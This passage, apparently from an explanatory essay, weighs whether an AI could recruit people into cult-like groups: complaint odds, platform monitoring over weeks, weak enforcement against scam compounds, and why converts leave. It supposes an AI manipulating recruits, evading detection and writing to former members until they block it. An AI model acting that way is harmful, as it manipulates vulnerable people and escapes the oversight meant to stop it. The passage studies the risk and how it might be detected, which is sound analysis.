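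The more people an AI recruiter contacts, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If one person in 1,000 would complain, the chance of at least one complaint is 63% after 1,000 contacts and almost 100% after 10,000. Platforms also hold records of conversations, and Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious patterns over weeks instead of checking each message alone. But a complaint helps only if somebody acts on it. Many scam compounds still operate even though they have thousands of victims and large buildings that anyone can see. An AI recruiter would not need a compound, and Pollak points out that police would find only separate people talking to their phones, with no visible group.

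Even if an AI got past these obstacles, many of its recruits would leave. Most of the converts Barker followed did, though not for lack of attention, since full-time members spent nearly all their time together. They left for reasons such as exhausting work, disappointment or missing their life outside, which more conversation might not have fixed. An AI might spot some of these problems earlier than a busy house leader would, and suggest a rest or a visit home. It could also keep writing to people after they left, at almost no cost, until they blocked it.
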